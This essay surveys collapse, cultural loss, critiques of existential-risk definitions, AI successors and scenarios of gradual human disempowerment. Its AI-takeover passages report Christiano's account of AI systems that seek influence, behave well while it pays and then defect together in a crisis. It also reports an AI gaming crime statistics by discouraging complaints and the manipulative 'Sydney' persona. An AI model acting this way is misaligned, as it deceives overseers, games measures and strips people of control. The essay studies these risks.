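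The overthrow of the Aztec empire did little for ordinary people in central Mexico. Most of them died, and the survivors still paid tribute. Kemp himself describes the Spanish conquest as one empire replacing another.

Kemp and Scott have a fair answer to some of this. States also kill people, through war, slavery and forced labour, so deaths during a collapse should be weighed against those the state would have gone on causing. And some people escape without any disaster. Kemp thinks "caged land", territory that was hard to leave, was one of the conditions that helped states dominate their subjects. The case that collapse freed people is therefore strongest where they could walk away and feed themselves, as some of the Maya may have done, and weakest where they depended on trade, as the olive growers of southern Spain did.

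Most people today depend on trade far more than those olive growers did. Kemp doesn't recommend collapse, and he expects a modern one to be worse than any before it. He told Wismayer that he was not an anarcho-primitivist, because eight billion people could not live by hunting and gathering without "multiple planet Earths".

### Peoples who have already lost a world

The Crow, who lived in what is now southern Montana and northern Wyoming, gave up hunting buffalo and moved onto a reservation in the late nineteenth century. In 1927, their chief Plenty Coups told the writer Frank Linderman that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and could not rise again, and that "after this nothing happened." He talked freely about his life before the mid-1880s. He said only "You know that part of my life as well as I do" about later years, according to *Radical Hope*, a book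 review in The Christian Century.

Much had in fact happened. Plenty Coups had farmed and had travelled to Washington to defend Crow land, so Jonathan Lear (2006), in *Radical Hope*, looks for another meaning in his words. Crow life had centred on hunting and war. A warrior who planted his coup-stick in the ground during a battle was declaring that he would not retreat past it. Once the buffalo had gone and the US government had outlawed war between tribes, this act was no longer possible, so nobody could succeed or fail at it. On Lear's reading, the Crow had lost the standards by which they told a good life from a failed one, and so events no longer had meaning for them.

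Population figures and most tests of continuity would not show this loss. The New York Review of Books says that many of the Crow survive but judges that "their culture is gone". That is an outsider's verdict on a people who still exist. Lear has kept up ties with them ever since, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*.

Plenty Coups's testimony partly avoids the circularity problem. He formed his values before the change and then lived with its results for four decades. He was a chief in a society that honoured warriors, so he had more to lose than most. But Linderman also interviewed Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, who told him she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Her testimony makes it harder to dismiss his grief as a defeated chief's regret.

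Lear is mainly interested in how a person should face such a loss. Plenty Coups believed that the Crow could have a good future, although nobody could yet say what it would look like. Lear calls this "radical hope", and argues that it can be reasonable even for people who have no standards for judging the life ahead. But such hope doesn't make the loss acceptable. The US government had left the Crow very little choice, and nobody should have put them in that situation, however bravely they hoped.

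Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, disputes the idea that the catastrophe lies in the future. Stories about climate change often warn of collapsing ecosystems, forced relocation and cultural breakdown, but Whyte argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured all of these under colonialism. In the nineteenth century, the United States moved some Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where they faced a new climate and lost their old relationships with plants and animals. According to Whyte, the Indigenous organiser Lee Sprague has said that Indigenous peoples already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopian future.

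Whyte thinks the ancestors of today's Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, would have been horrified by how little say their descendants have over their own affairs. He doesn't treat change itself as the loss. The Anishinaabe tell of a long migration in which home kept moving, and their political institutions changed with the seasons. His criterion allows very deep transformation, provided that people keep the power to direct it.

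Whyte also judges the present by a method he calls counterfactual dialogue, in which people ask how their ancestors would see today's situation and what their descendants would want from them. He argues that the ancestors would be more troubled by the lower standing of women and the lack of consent and trust between peoples than by the loss of particular customs. He thinks future generations would also want consent, trust and a better standing for women more than exact copies of old practices.

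The method considers the views of both earlier and later people, but living people have to speak for both. Whyte accepts that this is speculative and that the ancestors had flaws, but says the dialogue doesn't depend on perfect accuracy about them. A critic could reply that the imagined ancestors are likely to share the opinions of whoever imagines them. The same criticism applies to Carlsmith's reflective Aristotle.

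### Does the idea of existential risk favour one set of values?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the best-known definitions of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. It identifies three beliefs in this approach. Total utilitarians believe the right act is whichever produces the most total well-being, no matter who enjoys it. Transhumanists think it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human, perhaps as digital minds. Strong longtermists believe that effects on the far future should determine what we do in some decisions.

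The charge fits Nick Bostrom's definitions well. His 2013 scheme counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so it puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp reasonably doubt that most people would group the two futures together.

It is harder to show that Toby Ord's definition favors particular values, because it refers only to humanity's "potential" and leaves open what that is. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", an unhurried discussion of what it should become. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because nobody can tell which dangers threaten our potential without already having some idea of what it is. They add that Ord writes admiringly in his book about enhanced humans settling space. In one respect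 they prefer Bostrom's approach, because he states his values openly, which makes them easier for readers to reject.

Ord's defenders can answer that some dangers are bad on nearly any view. Nobody needs a complete theory of what is good to want to stop an asteroid, and Cremer and Kemp accept this. The disagreement begins with trade-offs. For example, Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop people from using very destructive technologies. Some people would welcome that protection, while others would see the surveillance state as one of the outcomes to prevent.

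A second dispute is about how unusual these values are. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men. The first figure is less damaging than it looks, because philosophers are divided among several theories and none has a majority. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be true. They object to a small group relying on its own values alone when it recommends policies that put everyone at risk.

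Democracy also leaves people out, because future people can't vote. If humanity survives, they may be most of the people today's decisions affect. A longtermist can therefore claim to speak for a disenfranchised majority. But this reply assumes that we have obligations to people who may never exist, which is part of what the critics dispute.

Other ethical theories give reasons to fear existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that even people who don't think extinction would be terrible are likely to want a term that covers a permanent totalitarian takeover. Cremer and Kemp agree that many theories condemn extinction, but they see little evidence that those theories give the same importance to vast numbers of future lives.

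Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of what might kill people from the ethics of which futures are good. This works for asteroids and pandemics, and it would stop journalists from reporting Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. It helps less if humanity survives in a very different form, because the dispute is then mainly about ethics. Cremer insists that their paper was meant to improve the field. In *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, she writes that she and Kemp don't hate longtermism, utilitarianism or transhumanism.

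### Contented successors

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens*. Under that definition, our species could disappear without an existential catastrophe if a suitable successor took over. The dispute is over what kind of successor would be suitable.

Suppose that in 300 years AI systems occupy the solar system. The last human has died of old age, and nobody forced the change. The successors are conscious and contented, but they have no friendships, art, curiosity or concern for justice. They know what these things were, and think the universe is better without them. They would call the change a great success, but we can learn no more from their approval than from that of the beings who want suffering.

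Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe. She thinks humans matter especially because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to build technology, support large populations and perhaps settle other planets. If their successors are also intelligent and sentient, the most important things may have survived. She even allows for successors that feel nothing themselves but create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

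Whether the contented successors pass her test depends on what well-being is. If it consists of pleasure, or of getting what one wants, they are doing very well. Some philosophers think a good life must contain certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not the person wants them. On that view, the successors could be perfectly happy and still have poor lives, so replacing humanity with them might be an enormous loss. An impartial observer gives equal weight to everyone's well-being, but this doesn't settle which account is right.

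In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a post about when an AI that isn't trying to do what people want would be a good successor. He distinguished whether an AI's own experiences matter morally from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. An AI could suffer and deserve our concern, yet still do worthless things with the universe.

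Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If the aligned future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth at least 90. The contented successors would probably fail this test. Their contentment is a reason not to mistreat them, but he cared more about what they would do with the other stars and galaxies, which they would fill with nothing we value.

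But he thought the golden rule might give us some reason to treat strange successors as we would want another civilisation to treat us, if they had evolved much as we did. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that good successors could recover about 25 per cent of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, though he said that more thought might take the figure down to zero or above 90. He still preferred aligned AI, because it would let people go on thinking before they did anything irreversible. He also warned that even if an AI was really more like an automated PepsiCo, companies could make it seem sympathetic, whatever it wanted.

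*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people too readily picture such an AI as wanting only to make paperclips or as having random desires. If that picture is wrong, the contented successors are unlikely. But we would still need to decide what to think of them if they did arrive.

How the successors came to have their desires might matter as well as the desires themselves. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that if people hand over control to AI, they should choose systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these differ from current practice. The author worries about AIs that make the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans permanent. If the successors had rejected friendship after long and honest thought, that would be some evidence that we had overrated it, but not if they had rejected it because friendless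 systems made more money.

The economist Robin Hanson is much more willing to accept successors with unfamiliar values. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs will be our descendants rather than an alien invasion. He uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, including culture. He expects AIs that learn love, laughter, law and music from us to pass these on, and he says natural selection favours instincts to support our descendants even when they differ greatly from us.

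He also argues that human values were never going to stay the same. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he reasons that culture has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, so if economic change becomes more than 50 times faster within a century or so, our human descendants will soon have values very different from ours too. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson makes a related objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He thinks their reasoning is too broad, because it would also count against any descendants whom training or natural selection had changed.

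These arguments differ over the contented successors, who have kept none of the love, laughter or music and so are hardly our descendants in Hanson's cultural sense. He would probably reply that real AIs won't be so alien, since they will have to fit into human jobs and institutions. Carlsmith finds this inference hasty, because a system can fit into an economy without sharing the values of the people in it.

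The appeal to natural selection is even weaker. Selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, but people who use contraception don't think they are making a moral mistake.

The remaining claim is that human values would have drifted anyway. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes a debate in which the AI researcher Katja Grace answers that some changes matter much less than others. She wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but she wouldn't want to stop valuing food that she enjoys. Much historical change may have been only in tastes, whereas the contented successors have lost the underlying values. If human descendants were going to lose them too, that might be a reason to worry about both futures rather than to accept either. Carlsmith follows the argument this far but is uneasy that it seems to call for more control over people not yet born. He adds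 that choosing which of two people will exist isn't brainwashing either of them, though modern AI training may be closer to brainwashing.

Some philosophers give special weight to humanity, or to things that people already love. Greaves cites Samuel Scheffler as someone who thinks extinction could be terrible for reasons other than lost well-being. Scheffler argues that much of what we do now, such as searching for a cure for cancer or passing on a tradition, has a point only if other people continue it. The contented successors would continue none of it, so their happiness couldn't make up for the loss.

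Bernard Williams went further and defended loyalty to our own species. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought it reasonable for humans to resist even if the aliens had calculated correctly. Machines that kept up our languages, sciences and music might satisfy Scheffler's reasons, but someone with Williams's loyalty would still consider them a poor substitute for human beings.

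One objection is that racists also claim to be loyal to their own kind. Carlsmith notes that critics of racism usually appeal to something people share, such as the ability to feel and think, which the successors also have. But he adds that every ethical view draws lines somewhere, and that tolerance has never required people to welcome a neighbour who wants to kill their children. Partiality also has limits. For example, a mother may feed her own children first, but she may not starve a stranger's. Similarly, special concern for humanity could justify refusing to build the contented successors, but not cruelty to them once they existed.

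## How is gradual disempowerment supposed to happen?

The story of the contented successors doesn't explain how people came to lose control without anyone forcing them out. The fullest account of how that might happen is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published in January 2025. They presented a revised version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at a leading AI conference that July. In their scenario, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone and each does roughly what its owner asks.

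### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these institutions depend on people. A government that ruins its taxpayers has less to spend, and soldiers who hate their government may refuse to fire on a crowd.

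This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A customer in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to be paid, and has money to spend because somebody else wants the customer's work. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American output has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output.

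If AI systems can do nearly all the work, employers and governments lose one of their reasons to treat people well. People also find it harder to put pressure on companies, since a strike does little harm to a company with hardly any human staff, and a boycott only works if the customers have money. Some companies already profit from harming people, for example by selling addictive products, and AI could help them do this better.

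The argument depends heavily on how far people are treated well because they are needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on their pensions because pensioners vote and other people care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that governments still need those workers. No government has ever been able to do without its people, so we can't tell from history how well votes and sympathy alone would protect them.

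### The economy

Companies would adopt AI because their competitors do. An AI system can work without rest, and its owner can copy it for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, and few such rules apply to AI. If people expect a trade to be automated, fewer of them train for it, which leaves fewer skilled workers to compete with the AI when it arrives.

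The first people to hand decisions over to AI usually gain from it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders and politicians whose AI advisers win them elections. Later, a company's directors overrule their AI's strategy and the share price plummets, so they can no longer afford to use their legal right to overrule it.

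*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that before workers compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If such a team works faster than people alone, it could win business even when its work reflects its human members' values poorly. Important work would then drift away from what people value. The study adds that deferring to an AI is harmful when it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions, but not in itself.

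Wages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over one task after another until none are left. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct an entire economy worth 100. Later the economy is worth 1,000, and people direct 200 of it, using dividends and government payments, while AI systems direct the other 800. People are now twice as rich but direct only a fifth of the economy. Bostrom's hobbyists, who grew richer while their share of all wealth shrank, were in a similar position. Growth figures would look excellent throughout, but by the end most economic activity might be building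 computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose.

Absolute disempowerment means that people lose the means to secure even their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways this could happen in a rich economy:

- AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If a family's income doubles but the price of food and heating triples, the same share of its income buys a third less of them.
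- Companies stop supplying things that only people need, because human customers have become a small part of the market.
- Markets become too fast and complicated for people to take part in or regulate.

Some goods, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might stay very cheap. A family could then have all the films it wanted but still be unable to afford a home.

Owning shares may not be enough to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But their loss was mostly relative, so the example is weaker evidence that owners would end up destitute.

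### Culture

Beliefs, customs and stories have always needed people to pass them on. Many harmful ones have spread anyway, but their dependence on people has limited the damage. A community that adopts a ruinous belief tends to lose out to its neighbours, and an ideology that kills its followers eventually has too few left to spread it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even read most of what circulates, this limit would disappear, because an idea could keep spreading with hardly any human believers.

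People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. A chatbot can offer patience, tutoring and something like affection at any hour, which few friends can. Part of the danger is that AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. Societies took decades to learn how to deal with spam and addictive social media.

Kulveit and colleagues give one small example of an idea spreading through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the data used to train later models. People then found that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave like Sydney. But AI companies now usually adjust their products to suppress the character, so this is also an example of people noticing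 and correcting a problem.

### The state

Governments have depended on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A ruler who wants a skilled workforce has to pay for schools, and one who wants a willing army may have to grant political rights. Governments that rely mainly on oil revenue tend to be less accountable, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be too. Norway, an oil-rich democracy, is a poor test of this argument because it also taxes its citizens' wages heavily.

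Automated police and armies would remove another check on government power, since human soldiers can refuse orders and a population can revolt as a last resort. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might stop a protest before it began. AI could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to understand without an AI.

At first, this might look like good government. Crime and petty corruption could fall while public services improved. Elections would go on, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters would have less and less effect on the result, which is relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance to manage.

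### How one loss speeds up another

An obvious defence is to use one institution to correct another. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would prevent poverty but shift economic power from citizens to the government, because citizens would depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on their taxes.

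They find similar problems with other remedies. A government that protects people from manipulative AI media gains power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control makes the government more vulnerable to anyone who manipulates them. Companies can also spend their profits on weakening the rules that restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades through lobbying and advertising. An AI company could use the same methods to get looser rules, earn more and then lobby harder.

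This is also their answer to people who expect humanity to notice the problem and stop it. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind its rivals, so the most powerful countries could be those whose people had the least influence. Still, the argument shows only that each remedy has a weakness, and a society could combine several, for instance by giving citizens their own shares in AI companies as well as a public income. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still change course, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

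### Two earlier accounts

Six years earlier, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had described a slow loss of control that begins because it is easier to train machines towards goals that can be measured quickly than towards what people really want. A police force could use AI to reduce reported crime, for example, and the AI might discourage complaints if that worked better than preventing crimes. People would correct such failures until the systems became too complicated for them to understand.

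The second half of his account is closer to a sudden takeover. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and would behave well as long as that gained them more of it. Then, in a war or some other crisis, many could stop cooperating at once. Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could be disempowered even if researchers succeed.

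One difference between Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe and a decisive one is that the damage spreads through many ordinary AI systems rather than one superintelligent system that reaches into everything. In her main example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

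Her scenario ends with institutions breaking down, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario they may function better than ever but no longer serve people. Her account faces the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites the spread of Covid-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent.

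### Has it begun?

People can rely on AI without having lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that they are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. No statistic from 2026 could show that both are gone, but some can be used to test the early steps of the mechanism.

One of those steps is that AI becomes able to replace human workers. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI systems freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is strong evidence that AI can do a growing share of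 skilled work. But the index doesn't measure how many clients have stopped hiring people, and a client who uses AI for a project still decides what the project is.

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of a country's income should fall. Workers receive this share as wages and benefits, and owners receive the rest as profits, dividends, rent and interest, as Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) explains. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the US share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. In early 2000 it was 63.9 per cent. Indeed Hiring Lab describes this series as a share of business output outside farming, so it isn't comparable with Kulveit and colleagues' figure of 60 per cent.

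AI can't explain most of this fall. Fortune (2026) reported that the share had dropped to 53.8 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. So it had fallen by about ten of the eleven percentage points by the time the best AI system could complete one in forty freelance projects. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker trade unions and globalisation.

The latest fall, of about one point in three quarters, is much faster than the earlier average of 0.4 points a year. That would fit the mechanism, but it is weak evidence because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its figures. Indeed Hiring Lab later gave the record low as 54.1 per cent, higher than the figure Fortune had reported in January.

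A falling labour share also doesn't show that anyone has lost power to AI. Another article in Fortune (2026) reports that corporate profit margins are breaking records, and those profits belong to shareholders, who are mostly people or institutions acting for people. So far, the figures show some people losing income to others, which could be an early stage of gradual disempowerment or just a less equal economy.

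Music is a test of the cultural part of the argument. In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads, but they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same were true in 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

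AI can therefore produce a large share of new songs without winning much of the audience. But Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so the low figure partly reflects a choice by people at the company. A competitor might find it cheaper to recommend AI music, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The figures also cover only one service and exclude songs that people wrote with some AI help.

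### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of how people would respond. He says their scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one bigger. Societies also have negative feedback, in which a change provokes reactions that limit it. For example, people who lose their jobs may strike, riot or vote for a party that promises to restrict AI.

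Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for example, protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. Fear of advanced AI could even cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

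He overstates how completely the others ignore resistance. Kasirzadeh mentions negative feedback in a footnote, and asks how people could tell when it is about to fail. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, though mainly to explain why AI surveillance might defeat them. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be badly directed and that countries that slowed down would soon fall behind.

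A better reply is that strikes work because employers need the workers, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI gradually removes that need. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites had less, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the early years, when workers can still do serious damage by stopping work. It is unclear whether people would organise in time, and he concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long while before unrest interrupted them.

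### How fast would it happen?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. All three also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI systems had written.

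If they are right, people have more time to respond. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on speed, and a slow change can still disempower people. Some of the bottlenecks also give people influence. For example, a regulator can refuse to approve a drug, and a manager can insist on checking a decision. Competition gives companies and governments a reason to remove these bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and speed up some of these steps, so a lot depends on whether the reforms leave people with real power to refuse.

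Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Christiano's post, doubted that a world only partly under human control could last. He argued that if AI systems mostly do what people want, people will use them to build better ones and undo the damage, and that if people can no longer undo it, they will soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano accepted that the slow phase might be brief, perhaps around a year.

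Kulveit and colleagues can answer the hopeful half of Shulman's argument. An AI that does what its owner wants may help the owner win a competition that leaves everyone with less influence, and no single owner can stop it. The pessimistic half is harder to dismiss, and if it is right, "gradual" would be a poor description of the final stage. Shulman could imagine a mixed outcome only if several centres of power stayed closely balanced. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while humans kept control of Japan's AI systems and robot army.

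## Is gradual disempowerment a catastrophe, a transformation or both?

"Disempowerment" can mean a slow loss of human influence that leaves people richer than ever or one that leaves them unable to buy food, and some of them might have voted for it. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example. After Leong (2024) shared the paper on a forum, Matthew Barnett objected that the word was vague because it could also describe people who receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income and still live very well. Dung agreed in the discussion that he could have been clearer, and said he had meant mainly perpetual oppression or extinction.

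### Three end states

Consider three places where the process could end. Each starts with about 8 billion people, takes 40 years and can't be reversed.

- Comfort without influence: AI systems do nearly all the work and make nearly all the decisions. People's incomes have doubled, but they can't change how the economy or the government runs, and nobody ever asked them.
- Destitution: AI-run businesses have outbid people for land, food and energy. The economy is enormous, but hunger, cold and untreated illness have cut the population to 4 billion.
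- Chosen handover: People have voted in free elections to let AI systems govern. They live comfortably, and most of them are glad they did it.

The table compares each end state against the thresholds, the tests of collapse and the existential definitions. Its last row comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, in which Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki treat a permanent loss of human influence as a kind of existential catastrophe in its own right.

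| Test | Comfort without influence | Destitution | Chosen handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: more than 50 victims or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident | No | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Yes | No |
| Forecasters: more than 10% of people die within five years | No | No, about 8% | No |
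| Kemp and colleagues: 25% of people die and vital systems fail within decades | No | Yes | No |
| Tainter: a rapid loss of complexity | Only if machines' roles don't count | Only if machines' roles don't count | Only if machines' roles don't count |
| Cumming and Peterson: lost identity and capital within 25 years, with lasting effects | No | No, too slow | No |
| Steel and colleagues: society can't meet most people's basic needs | No | Yes | No |
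| Premature extinction | No | No | No |
| Ord: very little of humanity's potential remains | Disputed | Yes, unless AI successors carry it on | Disputed |
| Greaves, with α = 0.5: more than half the expected value is lost | Depends on the value of self-government | Yes, unless AI successors carry it on | Depends on the value of self-government |
| Sienicki and Sienicki: permanent loss of influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

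The definitions give their strangest results for destitution, in which half of humanity is lost. If that loss is spread evenly over 40 years, the population falls by 1 − 0.5^(5/40), or about 8 per cent, every five years. That is below the forecasters' threshold, although one severe famine could push a five-year period above it. California's definition probably wouldn't apply either, because nobody could point to a single incident.

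Steel and colleagues' test needs some interpretation here. They ask whether a society has both the materials and the organisation to meet people's needs. This economy is large enough to feed everyone easily, but the society no longer has the organisation to do it. If we said that the capacity was still there but unused, a famine in the middle of plenty could never count as a collapse.

By Tainter's test, the answer depends on whether AI systems count as members of society. If nearly all human occupations disappeared within 40 years, human society would have lost most of its complexity, but a society that includes the AI systems would be more complex than ever.

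If people lost their influence but stayed comfortable, almost no test that counts deaths, money or unmet needs would class the outcome as a catastrophe. Most of the continuity criteria would class it as a transformation, because descent, language, living standards and country names would all continue. Parliaments would still meet, though they would decide very little. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk, but in its model people lose their jobs and then cannot afford what they need to survive. A society that stayed rich would not reach that last stage. Only the existential definitions could class comfort without influence as a catastrophe, and it would then be an existential catastrophe without being a global catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

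### From lost control to lost potential

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment in the economy would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if the quality of life never fell below its current level. Their reason is that humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends of its own choosing. They give this reason in one sentence, with a reference to Ord, so readers have to fill in the steps. One reconstruction is:

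1. People permanently lose the ability to direct most of the world's resources.
2. How good the future is depends largely on what those resources are used for.
3. Resources that people don't direct will mostly go to things of little or no value.
4. So most of the value the future could have held is lost, however comfortable people are.

The scenario supplies the first premise, and few people would dispute the second. The third is the weak point. Kulveit and colleagues assume it by describing an economy that spends almost all its resources on calculations with no human purpose. AI systems might instead cure animal diseases, explore mathematics or create new beings with good lives. People would then have lost control of the resources, but the resources would not be wasted.

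People can also waste resources themselves. Suppose that a humanity in full control has an equal chance of a future worth 100 and a future worth 10, so the expected value of keeping control is 55. If the comfortable outcome is worth 40, losing control reduces expected value by 15, or about 27 per cent, well short of Greaves's lower threshold. Measuring against the best possible future gives a loss of 60 per cent, but assumes that people would have used their power perfectly.

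Another difficulty is that people's share of the economy can shrink while the amount they control grows. If the economy grows a thousandfold and people end up directing 5 per cent of it, they direct fifty times as much as today's whole economy. That is plenty if a good future means that everyone alive has a good life. But if extra resources could always support more good lives, as a total utilitarian might think, then people have lost control over 95 per cent of what they could have done.

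The best defence of the third premise appeals to competition. If the firms and governments that survive are those that put everything into growth, they will, like the rivals of Bostrom's hobbyists, spend almost nothing on things that are good but unproductive. Waste is therefore a likely result of uncontrolled competition, though not of every future in which AI systems are in charge.

A second way to reach the conclusion is to hold that self-government is itself a large part of what makes a future good. For a future worth 100 and α = 0.5, the threshold is a loss of 50. If only welfare matters, comfort without influence might be worth 90, and the loss of 10 isn't existential. If self-government also counts heavily, the same outcome might be worth 20, and the loss of 80 is existential.

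The point where the verdict changes is easy to find. Let w be the fraction of the future's value that consists in people governing themselves, and suppose that the comfortable outcome keeps 90 per cent of everything else. Its value is

90 × (1 − w)

This falls below 50 when w is more than about 0.44, so someone would have to think that self-government makes up nearly half the value of the whole future to call the outcome existential. At Greaves's stricter threshold of α = 0.9, w would have to be above about 0.89, and an outcome worth 20 wouldn't count as existential. The formula also assumes that the two goods add up. Someone who thinks comfort is worthless without self-government would value the outcome at 0 and call it existential at either threshold.

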